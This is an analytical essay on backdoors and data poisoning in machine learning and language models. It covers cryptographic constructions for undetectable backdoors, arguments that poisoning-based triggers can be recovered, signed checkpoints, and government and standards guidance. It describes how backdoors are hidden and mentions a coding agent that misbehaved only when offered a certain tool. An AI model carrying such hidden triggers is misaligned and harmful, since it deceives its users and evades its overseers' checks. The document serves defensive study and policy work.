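*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test can detect a backdoor. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

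More exactly, honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers 1 or −1. The attacker's training produces a different classifier, h̃, and a key. For any input *x*, the holder of the key can quickly find a very similar input *x′* for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether it has been given *h* or h̃. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so the definition doesn't cover slower methods, which can take too long to be practical.

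The paper has two main results, which differ in what the defender can see:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender has | Answers to any questions put to the model | The full model and its training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Two simple kinds, including networks with one hidden layer |
| How the attacker hides the backdoor | A check for a valid digital signature in the input | Specially chosen "random" numbers in training |
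| What the proof assumes | Digital signatures are secure | Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve |

In the black-box construction, the attacker adds a part to the model that reverses its answer if the input contains a valid signature. Only the holder of the signing key can produce one, so a defender could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added part. In the white-box construction, the attacker avoids this by running the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampering only with the random numbers it uses.

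Both results assume that the attacker trains the model or can modify it directly, as a supplier or an insider could. They mean that no general test can clear every model from an untrusted source, but they don't show that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The white-box proof covers much simpler models that sort inputs into two classes, not the large networks and several training stages behind a chatbot. The black-box argument is easier to extend, since a signature check could in principle control a language model's output as well. This is a good reason not to trust tests that only examine a model's responses.

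An outsider who poisons data is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes a related argument about triggers. Suppose that training on a labelled sample *S* teaches a model to recognise a secret trigger rule. A defender can define

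h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

This *h* is a copy of the trigger rule, learned from examples. So a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem is to solve.

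The defender's weak point is the supply of examples, because a developer usually has no inputs known to trigger the backdoor before release. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who choose the poisoned inputs using the secret rule or write the backdoor directly into the weights. But once investigators have collected enough triggered inputs, mathematical difficulty can't protect the secrecy of a backdoor planted the way Kaneko describes.

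### Signed checkpoints and checksums

Developers can also use signatures defensively, by calculating a checksum of a model file (a hash like those that protect image datasets) and signing it with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the checksum and verify the signature with the developer's public key. If the checksum matches and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it.

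Checking a model's signature stops an attacker from swapping its weights for a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking the weights that are actually running as well as the stored file, ideally with hardware that an intruder can't easily alter. They also want several people to approve each release, so that one stolen password isn't enough to get a poisoned model signed.

A checksum is only as trustworthy as its source. Tanveer points out that an attacker who uploads a malicious model can supply a matching checksum with it. The original developer's signature also stops matching once anyone modifies the file, so users of a model compressed by a volunteer have to trust the volunteer.

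A cryptographic signature can prove where a model came from, but not that its training was clean or how it behaves. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a company unknowingly trains a compromised coding agent. The company could have signed that model correctly and delivered it unaltered to every customer.

Signing intermediate checkpoints, along with a record of the data and settings used, makes tampering during training easier to detect. If someone changes the weights between two stages, the next stage will start from a file that doesn't match the signed checkpoint. Tampering within a stage is much harder to detect, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, data and random numbers for each step, but expect storage to be a serious bottleneck. Training runs are also hard to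 repeat exactly, so an auditor who repeated one and got a slightly different model couldn't tell whether anyone had tampered with the original.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger guarantee, in which whoever trains the model must prove mathematically that they followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attack changes only those numbers. Producing it would take considerably more computing than the training itself. Even then, the proof would rule out only tampering with the procedure. If the agreed data were poisoned, training that followed the procedure exactly would still produce a compromised model.

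## Has security practice moved from guarding the platform to securing the model?

Governments and standards bodies now tell organisations to start protecting a model when they begin collecting its training data. Most of this advice is voluntary, and the European Union's legal requirement to guard against poisoning won't apply until December 2027. The advice relies heavily on record-keeping because nobody can yet tell developers how to make sure a model hasn't been compromised.

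In the United States, Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoned data and poisoned models as supply-chain attacks, but their taxonomy has no legal force. The National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, gives more detailed advice, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. It isn't binding either. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

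ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a formal European standard that lists what developers and operators "shall" do. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless a customer's contract requires it. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. The EU's AI Act, however, is law, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text of its cybersecurity requirements.

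| | Training data | Training infrastructure | Where a model came from | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Check downloads against published hashes and filter out poison, which may be very hard to find | Consider software, networks and storage along with data and models | Keep provenance records and treat models as untrusted | No |
| NSA | Keep a signed record of every change | Secure the training pipeline, and stop training if the database fails its certificate check | Ask the developer for assurances and a formal certification | No |
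| ETSI | Document the source of public data, and check and clean data | Separate development from other systems and limit access | Publish hashes, and re-run evaluations before using a released model | By choice or contract |
| European Commission, Article 15 | Take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate" | Nothing specific | Take measures against poisoned pre-trained components "where appropriate" | Yes, for high-risk systems |

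Attacks on the deployed service still get more space in some of this material. The taxonomy's part on generative AI has about two pages on supply-chain attacks and about eleven on attacks through prompts. This comparison slightly understates the coverage of upstream attacks, because Vassilev and colleagues also wrote nine pages on poisoning in the earlier part on predictive AI.

### Records for an attack that comes to light later

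ETSI says developers should document public training data because any poison that is discovered will probably be found after training. Developers must record how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it. The standard also recommends recording the address of each page and the time of collection. If investigators later learn that an attacker controlled a website during a particular month, the developer can check whether it collected anything from that site at the time. A match would show that the model might have trained on poison, but the developer would still have to find out what the model had learned and how to remove it.

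ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers "shall" publish hashes of the model components they share, but their threat modelling "should" address data poisoning. They must also test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but the testing provisions don't mention backdoors, so a company could probably meet them without looking for one.

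The requirements for users of other people's models are stricter. An operator that adopts a poorly documented model has to justify the decision in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with its users. It must also repeat the model's evaluations itself. These rules would at least slow down a company about to build a product on a coding agent from an unknown developer. They wouldn't necessarily expose an agent like those in *Kerkoporta*, which misbehaved only when the harness offered a particular tool.

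The NSA concentrates on changes to data after an organisation has collected it. It recommends that the organisation digitally sign the original version and that whoever makes a later change sign the new one. This would make it hard for an insider to edit the data secretly, but a poisoned web page collected before the first signing would still get a valid signature.

The proposed certification has a similar gap. Model providers would attest that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A developer that had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents could sign this statement in good faith. The guidance also suggests that providers supply test results for their filters, from which a customer could learn more.

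### Advice that doesn't fit backdoors

Later experiments make some of the NSA guidance look weak. It recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, but extra clean text made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted later in 2025. Clean data should still help against poison that makes a model worse in general.

The agencies also say that a slow change in performance probably means data drift, a growing mismatch between a model and the world it works in, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. This test may work for an attack on a system that keeps learning after release. But a model with a backdoor from pretraining is already compromised when it is released, and its performance on ordinary requests needn't change at all.

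For web-crawled data, the guidance recommends trusting content only if it appears on many websites. It gives the example of a captioned picture, which an attacker would have to poison on a large number of sites. The rule could backfire for political claims. The Pravda network republishes the same articles across dozens of sites, so a filter that counted sites without checking who ran them might treat the network's propaganda as well supported.

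The agencies accept that filtering at this scale is an unsolved problem. They consider prescribing exact methods impractical and call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

### What European law will require

Article 15 goes further than the American guidance by requiring providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components. But it covers only high-risk systems. An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the starting date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

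An ordinary coding assistant doesn't obviously belong to any of those categories, even though many of the most worrying experiments target coding agents. The article's general duty is also limited to resisting "unauthorised third parties", which clearly excludes a developer that hides something in its own model and may exclude an employee who misuses legitimate access.

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards organisations, is meant to show providers which measures are good enough for Article 15. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning and model poisoning, and another on testing a system's resistance to poisoning. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use something else and justify the choice in its documentation. That flexibility is sensible while the techniques are immature,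 but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the justification.

The draft also defines data poisoning broadly enough to include tampering with documents that a system retrieves while answering. A provider could therefore count blocking a propaganda site from live search as a measure against data poisoning, even though this doesn't change the model.

Public comments on the draft closed in Germany on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that standards for the AI Act could skip the usual formal vote if this consultation went well. They would then address any comments in the next version, so the first may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

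### Does integrity get less attention than secrecy?

Banerjee and Aarne argued in June 2026 that both government and industry neglect the integrity of AI systems. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to keep their services running. For confidentiality, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, describes who might steal a model and sets out levels of protection. Banerjee and Aarne say integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance.

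This complaint is partly out of date as a description of the documents. Vassilev and colleagues had mapped the attacks more than a year earlier, and NSA and ETSI had published concrete guidance. The complaint is still accurate on two points, because none of these documents defines levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers, and none is written specifically for the companies that train the most advanced models.

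What companies do in private is harder to judge. Banerjee and Aarne report that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun testing their models for political bias, the least worrying of their three grades of subversion. They describe infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control (limiting what a possibly compromised model can do) as significantly underdeveloped. Published guidance on securing the model is therefore ahead of the methods available for doing it.

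They make four proposals to the US government, each meant to use something that companies lack, such as experience with foreign spies.

In the proposed red-team exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private security firms would try to poison models. Splitting the work avoids the need for people who are expert at both. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. Its findings helped lead to what became US Cyber Command.

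The National Institute of Standards and Technology would add integrity to voluntary security standards for protecting model weights, at three levels based on RAND's.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate team | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees | 10 professionals | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
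| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years | Up to $1 billion |

Developers would also have to show users which model and system prompt they were dealing with, and which published behavioural rules the model had been trained to follow.

**A centre for sharing information** would let developers, data-centre companies and security agencies warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan already proposes such a centre, but only for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the companies that build the models to take part. They also want legal protection for sharing details of attacks such as data poisoning, because existing antitrust exemptions may not cover such sharing.

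American research agencies would hire three programme managers to lead new research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling untrusted AI. Part-time posts and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area would help recruit people who won't leave their current jobs or move east.

The levels in the second proposal suit break-ins better than poisoning from outside. Stealing weights from a well-defended company takes skill and money, so an attacker's budget is a reasonable guide to the danger. Poisoning can be as cheap as buying expired domains or posting comments, so a small group might manage it. A company that met the first level might keep such a group out of its buildings but still train on text the group had published.

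Banerjee and Aarne present their proposals as avoiding regulatory burdens, but the proposals include compulsory exercises in the third year. The voluntary standards could also become hard to avoid if the government bought only from companies that met them. That might be good, but it would amount to regulation through purchasing. The dispute over Claude has already shown how much a supplier-risk designation can matter to a company.

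Senior executives are harder to guard against when security relies on a developer's own controls. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security rules, justify unusual access and influence internal reviews. Requiring several people to approve a change offers less protection if the approvers all report to the person who wants it.

### Starting from what an attacker can reach

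In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid propose starting with the assets in an AI system and working out what each weakness would let an attacker do to those assets. This method doesn't require a choice between securing the platform and securing the model.

They contrast this with top-down frameworks such as ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS describes the steps of an attack and common techniques for each step. A defender checks whether someone could carry out those steps against a particular product, then repeats the check for the next attack. OWASP's catalogue can also be used to find threats, and it already includes the development environment. ETSI refers readers to both catalogues, but its standard doesn't require them to follow either.

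In the asset-centric method, the defender analyses the product once and reuses the results. There are eight kinds of asset:

- inputs and outputs
- explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results
- hyperparameters, such as the learning rate

Nine capabilities describe what an attacker can do to an asset. Four involve reading it, from seeing all of it to observing only how often the system uses it. Four involve changing it, and one is making it unavailable.

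An attacker's capabilities over one asset carry over to others, usually in a weaker form. For example, someone who posts a comment on a web page can change it however they like. If a crawler collects the comment, the attacker has contributed to the dataset and may influence the model trained on it, and through the model, its outputs. Indirect prompt injection works similarly, since an attacker who controls a tool's description contributes to the model's input and influences its output. A security team can therefore analyze both attacks together and see where they overlap.

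The method also suits companies that buy models they can't inspect. They list their assumptions about the supplier, such as that no outsider can change its training data, and work out what would follow if each were wrong. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also want teams to justify these assumptions, which for a closed model may mean relying on the supplier's word.

A backdoor does not fit well with the rule that capabilities get weaker along the way. The attacker controls a tiny part of the dataset and has almost no effect on most outputs, but may determine exactly what the model writes when the trigger appears. The term "influence" covers both this control and a preference that shifts by two or three percentage points, so the analysis can show that a route exists but not how dangerous it is. A team still needs experiments to measure the danger.

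### What would it cost small and open developers?

Some of these measures take little effort or storage. A crawler can save the address and date of each page automatically. At 100 bytes per record, the records for the 2 billion pages in a Common Crawl release would need about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Recording the training process takes far more storage. A 520-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about one terabyte, so saving it after each of, say, 100,000 training steps would take about 100,000 terabytes, before adding the gradients and other data that Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping.

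Staff time is likely to be the greater burden. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. For instance, they recommend dividing the work on data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They admit that this could produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who do understand it.

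Keeping filters secret is meant to stop attackers from testing their poison against them before publishing it, but it would be especially awkward for open projects. Graf and colleagues needed Dolma 3's published corpus and tools to measure how many planted comments survive filtering. A closed developer can keep its defences secret and still hire outside testers, but an open project that did the same would lose much of what makes it useful to researchers, including those who look for weaknesses in its filters.

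The NSA guidance advises organisations not to use web-crawled data that they lack the resources to check properly until there is some system for establishing trust in it. Language models need vast amounts of text, so a small developer that followed this advice might have to give up pretraining and build on a larger company's model. If many did so, more products would share the weaknesses of the same few models.

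ETSI's standard isn't designed for academics whose systems will never be deployed, and ETSI accepts that some provisions apply less to open-source models. But the standard's definition of a developer includes individuals who adapt a model, so a volunteer who releases a compressed version could face much the same duties as a large company. The standard is free to download, while the draft for Article 15 costs at least €149.80 in Germany.

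Banerjee and Aarne avoid part of the problem by limiting their proposals to frontier developers. This spares small developers the expense, and a compromised frontier model could do more damage because more people depend on it. But many of the demonstrated attacks involve open-weight models and datasets that anyone can download, whose users would get little protection from rules that cover only a few large companies.

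Shared tools could protect small developers without requiring each one to build its own defences. For example, Carlini and colleagues added hash checks to a popular tool for downloading image datasets. Sites that host models and datasets could similarly check signatures and scan files for everyone who downloads them.
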